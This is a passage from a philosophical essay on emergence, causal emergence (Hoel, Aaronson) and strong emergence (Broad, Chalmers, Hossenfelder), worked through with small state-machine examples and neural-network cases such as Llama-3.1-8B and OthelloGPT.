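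The counter is deterministic in both cases, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the description. The observer can remove this uncertainty by remembering earlier readings. For example, if the description has just changed from high to low, the number must be 0.

A higher-level description sorts a system's detailed states into groups. It is closed if it predicts its own next state as well as the full description would. In a deterministic system, any two states in the same group must lead to states that also share a group. If chance plays a part, all the states in a group must have the same probability of leading to each group. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) also requires each group to represent the detailed states it summarises well enough. For example, if a counter goes up by one at each step, knowing whether its value is even or odd is enough to predict whether the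 next value will be even or odd, but not to recover the value itself.

### Emergence as a new set of variables

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) propose reserving the word "emergence" for cases where a network has formed new coarse-grained variables that explain or predict its behaviour. These variables must screen off the weights and the values of individual neurons, so that someone who knows the variables no longer needs those details. Their example is fluid physics, which uses bulk properties such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without following individual molecules.

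A sudden jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A program may start to work only when its last part is added, but that does not make its success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues look for signs such as internal reorganisation as the network grows, compressed representations that the network uses, or a small "alphabet" of features from which it builds everything else.

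Some researchers ask for more evidence of emergence in language models than in crystals. Nobody designed quartz to be piezoelectric; it is piezoelectric because of the way its atoms bond. Training adjusts every weight of a language model and fills the model with knowledge from text, so an impressive ability may be what the training put there. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish emergence, and researchers have to identify both the high-level property and the low-level mechanism behind it.

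Krakauer and colleagues use OthelloGPT as an example. It is a transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states represented the board, which it had never been shown. Krakauer and colleagues count this as possible emergence but have doubts, because another study described the supposed model of the board as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used this model to predict legal moves. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-recognition networks, in which a change in the statistical pattern of the weights coincided with better performance.

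The network that adds numbers on a circle seems a good candidate for emergence by these standards, because a few angles summarise what its many neurons do. Nanda and colleagues found those angles by studying the weights, so this kind of emergence is compatible with deducing the higher-level description from the lower-level one. The best evidence for it is an account of how the higher-level variables follow from the lower-level ones.

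### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a bolder claim, that a coarse description can be more informative about causes than a complete one. He calls this causal emergence, and he introduced the theory with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causal structure by effective information, which one calculates as follows:

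1. Set the system to each of its n possible states with equal probability.
2. Let it run for one step.
3. Calculate how many bits the state before the step, X, and the state after it, Y, share.

The result is

EI = log₂ n − H(X|Y).

The first term is the entropy of the n equally likely starting states, and the second is the information loss. In a deterministic system, their difference equals H(Y), the entropy of the next state.

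A system with four states is enough to show causal emergence. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, while state 4 leads to itself. If all four starting states are equally likely, the next state is 1 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, so

EI = ¾ log₂ (4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.811 bits.

The remaining 1.189 of the original 2 bits are lost, because state 1 does not show which of three states came before it.

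The short description groups states 1, 2 and 3 into A and calls state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B, so the short description is closed. To calculate its effective information, Hoel sets the system to A half of the time and to B half of the time. The next group is then equally likely to be A or B, and no information about the starting group is lost, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.189 bits more than for the full description, and the difference is the causal emergence.

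Grouping states cannot increase effective information if the system's rule is reversible. Hoel gives the example of a four-state system that goes from state 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 back to 1. Each state has only one possible predecessor, so no information is lost and the effective information is the full 2 bits. Any grouping has at most three groups, and so at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits when he groups the gates suitably. Three copies of the four-state rule give the same figures. If the gates form three pairs and both gates in a pair receive the same two signals, each pair switches on in one of four cases and contributes 0.811 bits before grouping and 1 bit after.

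Random noise can also produce causal emergence, because grouping can hide unpredictable differences between states. A deterministic system has no noise, so any gain in effective information must come from merging. Information loss is therefore necessary for causal emergence in such a system, but it is not sufficient. If states 1 and 2 lead to 1 while 3 and 4 lead to 3, the rule loses 1 bit, but the effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping the pairs. The first example has a gain because its groups differ in size.

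Other measures of emergence, such as the persistent mutual information that Gmeiner examines, are higher for systems that keep more information about their distant past. If the four starting states are equally likely, the reversible rule preserves 2 bits about its starting state because it cycles through the same four states forever, while the merging rule preserves only 0.811 bits. The reversible rule therefore scores higher on this measure, although it has no causal emergence.

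### Aaronson's objection

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the gain in effective information comes from the choice of starting probabilities, and he called the whole result "a normalization issue". His example is a system with eight states, seven of which lead to state 1 while the eighth leads to itself. Grouping the seven raises the effective information from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. But if all eight states are equally likely, the group of seven has a probability of 7/8, whereas the calculation for the grouped system gives it 1/2.

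The same check works for the four-state rule:

| Description | Starting probabilities | Information about the next state (bits) | Maximum for that many states or groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 each | 0.811 | 2 |
| Groups A, B | 1/2 each | 1 | 1 |
| Groups A, B | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.811 | 1 |
| States 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows give the original comparison. In the third row, the group probabilities follow from four equally likely states, and the gain disappears. The fourth row instead changes the state probabilities. If the experimenter starts the system in state 4 half of the time, the full description also provides 1 bit.

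When both descriptions are based on the same probabilities, the short one cannot provide more information about the next state than the full one. The full state determines which group it belongs to, so the data processing inequality rules out any gain. Aaronson points out that nobody can work out the state from the group.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) replies that each level of description needs its own experiment. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter turns the switch up half the time and down half the time. If the probabilities had to follow from equally likely arrangements of atoms, the experimenter would first have to count the arrangements that correspond to "up" and "down". The strength of the connection between switch and bulb would then depend on facts about atoms that have nothing to do with either.

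In a comment on Aaronson's post, Hoel also denied that his theory conflicts with the data processing inequality, which he says applies only to messages already received. Shannon showed that a sender can get more information through a noisy channel by choosing signals well, and Hoel compares a coarse description to such a choice. For the four-state rule, a sender who treats states 1, 2 and 3 as one signal and sends it as often as state 4 can transmit 1 bit per step, the most the rule allows.

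Hoel is right that experimenters usually vary the causes they are studying evenly, without regard to atoms. But his comparison then involves two different experiments, and the higher figure comes from changing the experiment. An experimenter who started the system in state 4 half the time and recorded its full state would get the same 1 bit. So the gain does not show that the full description is missing information about what the system will do.

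*Causal Emergence* (2022) makes a related criticism of the averaging in the theory. Setting a system to a group means setting it to each member of the group equally often, and the members may have different effects. In the four-state rule, setting the system to a group made of states 3 and 4 would lead to state 1 half the time and state 4 half the time, although each state alone has a definite result. The paper also finds that leaving out a variable before grouping states can give a different answer from leaving it out afterwards.

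Hoel admits he has not proved that effective information is the uniquely right measure of causation, and he considers this a better objection than Aaronson's. The choice of probabilities is still a matter of definition. For example, *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) again makes all groups equally likely. According to *Emergence* (2025), a rival theory by Rosas and colleagues examines how variables jointly provide information, which avoids having to choose a grouping.

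### The second version of the theory

In *Now published*, a post announcing a new version, Hoel conceded that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with two more basic ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect does not follow when the cause is absent.

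In the four-state rule, every state is fully sufficient for its successor, but states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1. If state 2 does not occur and the other three states are equally likely, state 1 still follows with probability 2/3, so the necessity of state 2 is 1/3. States 1 and 3 have the same necessity, and state 4 is fully necessary for state 4 to follow, so the average over the four states is 1/2. The groups A and B are each fully sufficient and fully necessary for what follows, so grouping raises the average necessity to 1.

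This gain does not depend on making A and B equally likely, because A is necessary for A and B is necessary for B as long as both can occur. Hoel can therefore answer the objection about probabilities, and he reports gains even when the groups inherit their probabilities from the states.

He also gives an information-theoretic version of the new measure, which for a deterministic system is the information about the next state as a fraction of the maximum. The four states score 0.811/2 ≈ 0.406. The groups score 1 with equal probabilities and 0.811 with inherited probabilities. In the inherited case, the information is still 0.811 bits, and the score rises only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1.

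The new measure reflects how many of a description's distinctions affect what happens next. The grouping removes the distinction between states 2 and 3, which has no effect on the next state. This also explains why the rule with two equal pairs shows causal emergence under the new measure but not under the old one. The pairs still provide 1 bit, but after grouping that is the full maximum instead of half of it.

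The revised measure no longer reflects how many states a system has. A switch with two positions and a dial with 256 positions both score 1 if each position has its own effect, whereas the original measure gave the switch 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. Hoel says that one can include the number of states again when it matters.

The new theory assigns contributions to several levels along a path from the most detailed description to the shortest useful one, whereas the old theory selected a single best level. In the four-state example, one path groups states 1 and 2, then adds state 3. The information-theoretic score rises from 0.406 to 0.579 and then to 1, so the two steps contribute 0.174 and 0.421. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis from one path to all the levels of a system. It distinguishes "top-heavy" systems, where the coarse levels contribute most, from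 "bottom-heavy" ones.

Hoel accepts that a system has no causal emergence under any version of the theory if each of its states has exactly one successor and one predecessor. The universe would be such a system if the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic and reversible. He replies that almost no causal model in science covers the whole universe, and that nobody could intervene on it from outside. The same limit applies to Bennett's reversible computers because they never merge states, even if they produce the same outputs as ordinary computers.

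### Causal emergence in neural networks

The exclusive-or network contains a case of causal emergence. The neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 0 for three of the four inputs and 1 for the other, so its effective information is 0.811 bits. If one describes its input only as "both on" or "not both on" and makes these equally likely, its effective information rises to 1 bit. This increase is not evidence that the neuron does something one could not deduce from its weights.

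Hoel suggests that the new theory could help researchers interpret deep neural networks, and cites earlier work that found that effective information changed as artificial networks learned. Applying the theory to a large model would be difficult because the number of ways to group states grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 4,140 for eight and about 52 trillion for 20. A faster method estimates the gain without trying every grouping, but it needs a table of how each state leads to the next. Llama-3.1-8B's last-token state alone has far too many possible values to list in such a table.

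The result would also depend on which part of the model is examined. If a set of prompts all lead to different last-token states, the step from prompt to state loses no information, and grouping the prompts cannot raise the effective information. The step from the state to a single chosen token merges many states, so grouping could raise the effective information much more there.

### What the higher level adds

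The four-state example loses information in two ways. The rule sends states 1, 2 and 3 to the same next state, so the next state does not show which of them came before. The short description also omits which of the three the system is in now, although the full description specifies it. Neither loss makes the future harder to deduce from the full description.

The higher level can also be deduced. Once A and B are defined, the rule implies that A leads to A and B leads to B. Calculating the effective information of all 15 groupings even shows that this one has the most. Hoel accepts that the most detailed description of a system determines all the coarser ones. He presents causal emergence as compatible with full reducibility, so it is not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. Causal emergence therefore gives no reason to doubt step 3 of the argument, even though it depends on information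 loss in a system whose rules are all known.

Hoel thinks the higher level gives better answers to questions about causes. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in the room could predict the reading. But many other arrangements of molecules would have produced the same reading, so the temperature was necessary for it and the exact arrangement was not. Simon DeDeo, an information theorist who did not work on the theory, defended a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), saying that "a more fine-grained description would actually miss those causes".

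Aaronson accepts that such explanations are useful. He is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched, and sees no conflict with the fact that his nose consists of particles whose laws determine what it does. But he rejects the suggestion that higher-level causes are a problem for reductionism. His disagreement with Hoel is mostly about how to measure causes, since both accept that the lower level determines the higher one.

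Krakauer and colleagues see saved effort as the main benefit of a higher-level description. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict whether it will stand. Someone who understands the network that adds on a circle can likewise predict its answers from a few angles, and knows which part of the calculation to change. The weights contain those angles, but a list of the weights does not show which combinations of weights matter.

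## Whether strong emergence requires information loss

The best-known defenders of strong emergence, Broad and Chalmers, do not claim that a system destroys information. Broad thought nature contains laws that a description of the parts leaves out, and Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on such laws. Step 5 of the argument requires them to demonstrate a loss that neither theory predicts. Some other accounts include claims that someone could test on a running network, and one, by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, comes close to describing a real loss.

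### Laws that connect two levels

In *The Mind and its Place in Nature*, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited skill in mathematics and the power to perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule and the changes it causes in a person's nose and nerves. But Broad thought the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like, or that it smells at all, without smelling it or asking someone who had, because it lacks a law that connects this structure with this smell. Broad thought chemistry and biology might need similar laws, and he used the term "trans-ordinal" for laws that connect one level, or order, of complexity with the next.

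On this view, the archangel's description is incomplete because it lists the parts and their laws but omits the link between levels, not because anything has disappeared from the molecule. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, quotes a defence of Broad according to which we can still explain an emergent property by citing the law that links it to its base, although that law is a brute fact.

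Measuring information loss cannot show whether Broad was right. Suppose a device has two cells, each equally likely to be on or off, and gives off a smell only when both are on. Someone who knows the state of the cells and has seen the device at work lacks 0 bits about the smell. Someone who knows only whether there is a smell lacks 1.189 bits about the cells, as with the neuron that computes AND. Both figures are the same whether the smell follows from chemistry the archangel already knows or from a separate law of nature, because they depend only on which cell states go with the smell.

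If each of the four states had its own smell, the information loss would fall to zero, because the smell would identify the state. But the archangel would then have four smells to learn about instead of one. So the number of facts that nobody can deduce could rise while the information loss falls.

Someone could propose a linking law that involves information loss, for example that a smell appears wherever a device merges two states. We could then measure information loss to predict where smells would appear, but we would still have to smell something to get evidence for the law.

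### Consciousness as a further fact

Chalmers's clearest case of strong emergence is consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also thinks one can describe, without contradiction, a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. In our world, physical states determine conscious ones, but only because additional laws connect the two.

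This claim could be true even if physics predicted the movement of every particle. Two people could agree about every number in a language model's states, every word of its output and the information lost at every layer, and still disagree about whether it feels anything. More measurements of the same kind would not settle the question.

Chalmers's reason for rejecting step 3 of the argument doesn't depend on whether the system keeps a record of its past. His reasoning therefore doesn't imply that running the model on one of Bennett's reversible machines, which lose no information, would add or remove an experience.

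### Whether the whole changes what the parts do

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, present a dilemma for strong emergence. Suppose a theory of the parts predicts how a large collection of them will behave. If the prediction is right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the theory. If it is wrong, the theory was wrong or incomplete. Neither case seems to allow higher-level behaviour that nobody could deduce from a correct, complete theory of the parts.

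Hossenfelder makes a similar point about particle physics in *What is emergence?* (2020). She argues that strong emergence would require some objects to behave in ways that conflict with the standard model, the current theory of elementary particles, and says nobody knows of an example. In reply to a reader, she adds that a derivation can exist even if nobody can carry it out.

Chalmers can accept that physics predicts all behaviour correctly, because his claim is about experience. But if physics alone explains every movement of a person's lips, consciousness seems to make no difference to what people say about it. Downward causation, in which a higher level changes what its parts do, would avoid this problem. It would also leave evidence, unlike a further fact that has no effect on behaviour.

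Carroll and Parola describe what it would take. In simplified form, their equation for one part of a system is

next state = own behaviour + influence of other parts + σ × influence of the higher level.

The factor σ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero in experiments on a few particles and nonzero only in special arrangements, such as a brain. A theory of particles could then pass every laboratory test and still fail for brains. Carroll and Parola call this "augmented" emergence. They see no reason in current physics to believe in it and many to doubt it, including the need to respect conservation laws.

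They also describe a milder case, in which the extra influence depends only on the parts. Batch size on a busy server affects the results only because it changes the order of additions, but someone who noticed the effect might likewise think that the crowd of users was influencing the arithmetic.

A network with known weights is a good place to look for downward causation, because its rules specify exactly what each part should do. The simplest test is to run the network again with the same weights, inputs and operations, in the same order, and compare the results bit for bit. If a higher-level influence varied between runs, the results would differ. Programs that fix the order of additions have passed this kind of test, producing the same answer 1,000 times.

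Agreement between two full runs is not quite enough, though, because an influence that depended only on the network's state would change the result in the same way each time. A stricter test would record every number during a run, then use a second machine to recalculate each neuron separately from its recorded inputs. That machine would handle only one neuron at a time, so the arrangement that supposedly switches on the influence would never occur there. For the input (1, 1), for example, the exclusive-or network's middle neurons should give 2 and 1. If the first gave 3 whenever the whole network was running but 2 whenever it was calculated alone, the difference would need an explanation.

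Hardware faults and programming errors would be explanations to consider before downward causation. A defect or a stray particle sometimes flips a bit in a chip, but a defect would stay with one chip, and stray particles would strike at random. An effect of downward causation would have to appear on every type of chip whenever the network reached the same state, and remain after programmers had checked the code.

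The reproducibility of digital computers is strong evidence against any influence large enough to change their results. It is weaker evidence against smaller influences, because digital circuits push every voltage back towards one of two levels, so a slight disturbance of the electrons disappears before it can change a bit. Brains have no comparable mechanism that makes every signal exact, so a successful replay of a network shows little about them. Such a replay is also consistent with Chalmers's view, since he can expect every bit to match.

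Some physicists argue that downward causation is common. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, uses crystals as an example. The basic laws are the same at every position and in every direction, but a crystal's atoms sit in particular places, and this arrangement allows vibrations that behave like particles. Ellis concludes that nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from the basic laws alone, because those laws have a symmetry that the crystal lacks. He extends his account to digital computers.

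Training a neural network breaks a symmetry too. The training rules treat neurons in the same layer alike, so two that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical corrections and stay identical. If they start with different random weights, one may learn to detect vertical edges in a picture and the other horizontal ones. The rules and the starting weights together determine which neuron does which job. A micro-description includes both the laws and the state, so broken symmetry gives no reason to think that the description omits anything about a network.

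*Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019), by the physicist Barbara Drossel, argues that belief in complete microscopic laws rests more on metaphysical commitment than on evidence. Even if she is right about nature, engineers designed the arithmetic of a network, and anyone can check it neuron by neuron. *Fundamental Physics and Middle-Sized Dry Goods* (2025) questions both Ellis's and Drossel's arguments and suggests that the wider dispute depends on an unclear idea of what "reduction" means.

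### When the link between scales breaks

Hossenfelder also looks for a way strong emergence could be possible in *The Case for Strong Emergence* (2019). Her proposal concerns how physicists get from a theory of small things to a theory of large ones. The strength of a force can depend on the scale at which physicists measure it. For example, the force between quarks weakens at smaller scales. Equations connect the strength at one scale to that at the next, so physicists can in principle start with the small-scale theory and derive the large-scale one.

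This derivation would fail if the strength, as a function of scale, had a singularity. By this Hossenfelder means a point beyond which one cannot continue the function, and she stresses that nothing has to become infinite there. Beyond such a point, physicists would need new starting values to describe larger objects.

A simple function shows how this could happen. Let

f(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0, and f(x) = c·e^(−1/x) for x > 0,

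where c is any number. The curve is flat up to 0 and then leaves zero so gradually that its slope at 0 is 0, as is the rate at which the slope changes, and so on without end. This is true for every value of c. Someone who knew the curve perfectly up to 0 therefore could not work out how high it would be at 1. If x stood for scale, c would be a new fact about large objects.

Hossenfelder's case is closer to what step 5 requires than any loss in a language model. When two prompts share a state, only the input is uncertain, whereas in her case even a complete small-scale theory would leave the large-scale theory uncertain. But no process would have erased the missing number, because the small-scale theory never contained it.

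Hossenfelder says she knows of no case where this happens. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Sabine Hossenfelder attempts to find real free will in the laws of physics* (2018), compares her idea to a suggestion that the laws governing the planets stop for one second every four billion years. He argues that we can't exclude that either, but have no reason to take it seriously. A commenter in Andresen's forum thread *Dear Sabine Hossenfelder* objected instead that another theory might make the same physical predictions and allow the derivation to continue past the break.

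A third doubt is whether reduction should be thought of as a chain of scales. *QCD and Reductionism* (2019), from the blog 4 gravitons, points out that the theory of quarks could apply at every scale, however small. Each version would follow from one at a smaller scale, so no version would be the lowest. At the limit of zero size, the force would vanish. Most people who say that biology reduces to chemistry, by contrast, have a few distinct levels in mind, with one at the bottom.

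Neural networks do have a bottom level for this purpose, namely the stored numbers and the operations on them. We can calculate what a large network does directly from that level, without first deriving theories for larger and larger groups of neurons. If a curve that predicts the abilities of large models from small ones broke, that would therefore be a failure of the forecast only.

The nearest analogue within a network is the choice of a token at temperature zero. The formula that turns scores into probabilities divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and the program chooses the token with the highest score instead. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the program needs a rule to break the tie, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. The formula can't supply this rule, because it gives the tied tokens equal probabilities at every temperature above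 zero. The rule is therefore a new fact that enters at the singular point, as in Hossenfelder's proposal, but it can be read in the code.

Philosophers of physics disagree about whether singularities matter for emergence. According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), Robert Batterman argues that no derivation connects the laws of heat to the mechanics of particles at a critical point, such as the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism. The correlation length, the distance over which particles influence one another's alignment, becomes infinite at that point. In *Less is Different* (2011), Jeremy Butterfield rejects defining emergence by singular limits. He gives four examples that combine emergence with reduction, and only two involve such a limit.

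A network, like a real piece of iron, is finite. The correlation length in the iron cannot exceed the size of the piece, and an average over the network's neurons is always a finite sum divided by the number of terms. Hossenfelder herself is unconvinced by supposed failures of reduction that require infinitely many parts.

### Including what the parts can do together

Whether anyone can deduce a higher-level property also depends on what counts as a property of the parts. Sodium forms a water-soluble salt when it combines with chlorine. If a complete description of sodium includes this disposition, anyone who has it can deduce that salt dissolves in water, and Broad's example fails. The same method seems to work against every supposed case of strong emergence, which the philosopher Elanor Taylor calls the collapse problem.

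According to Fritzman, Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson reply that sodium and chlorine are only preconditions for a strongly emergent power, which the whole has more directly. Taylor doubts that anyone can justify this distinction without already assuming strong emergence. Fritzman expects the debate to end in a draw.

Another of Fritzman's replies depends on how much information a complete list of dispositions would contain. Sodium and chlorine atoms normally combine in equal numbers, but at very high pressures they form other compounds. Researchers predicted several at 20 to 200 gigapascals and then produced two, NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl. A full account of the two elements would have to cover every pressure, temperature and combination with other substances. Fritzman concludes that strong emergence is everywhere, because he argues that such an account of everything in nature would take more time than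 has passed since the Big Bang and more information than the universe holds, which physicists have estimated at between about 10⁸¹ and 10¹²³ bits.

Fritzman's conclusion does not follow, because a short rule can replace an enormous list. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹²⁸ possible prompts of 25 tokens, so a list of its answers would exceed even the highest estimate of how much information the universe can hold. But the weights take up only about 128 billion bits, and with the code they are enough to compute the answer to any one of these prompts. Fritzman accepts that deduction may succeed in particular cases but thinks the critics of strong emergence must make it succeed in all of them, whereas a question about one network's answer to one prompt requires it to succeed only in that case.

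Fritzman also considers the objection that an ideal reasoner need not fit inside the universe. He answers that such a reasoner would not be physical, and that even deductions nobody carries out require information to exist. This changes the meaning of "in principle" from what follows from a description to what the universe has the capacity to compute. Murialdo and colleagues make the same change in their argument based on the halting problem. In both cases, the universe would never have held the missing information, so no system could have lost it.

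The collapse problem does show that step 3 must specify what a micro-description may include. One could list, as a property of each weight, that it helps to produce fluent French when combined with the other weights. Fluency would then be deducible, but only because the list already mentioned it. Computing a forward pass requires no such entries, so the claim that outputs are deducible is not true merely by definition.

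### Facts that depend on the rest of the world

The weights, the input and the code do not determine every fact about a network's output, so some of these facts do not follow from them. Suppose a model completes "The tallest building in the world is" with "the Burj Khalifa". That sentence will become false when somebody finishes a taller building, even if the weights never change.

Information theory can describe the gap between predicting a model's answer and knowing whether it is correct. Suppose a model always answers "heads" while somebody tosses a fair coin in another room. Someone with the weights and the code can predict the answer with certainty but lacks 1 bit about whether it is correct. Looking at the coin supplies that bit. The network didn't lose the bit, because it never contained the result of the toss.

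The same is true of reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In a thought experiment from the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that "water" refers to different substances there and on Earth, even if the inhabitants of both planets are alike on the inside. If he is right, two models with identical weights could likewise produce the same sentence about different things.

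Truth and reference are therefore exceptions to step 2, the claim that the weights, input and rules determine every outcome. Strong emergence requires the base to determine the higher-level property, so truth and reference do not strongly emerge from the network. Adding the building, the coin or the lakes to the description removes the exception.

Information loss can still affect what someone can work out about reference. Suppose one developer trains the one-weight model, which learns the average of its examples, on temperatures of 1 and 3 degrees in Oslo, and another trains it on 0 and 4 degrees in Bergen. Both models end with a weight of 2 and answer "2", but one answer is about Oslo and the other about Bergen. Training has erased the difference between the examples, so nobody could deduce from the weight which city an answer is about, though a record of the training would show it.
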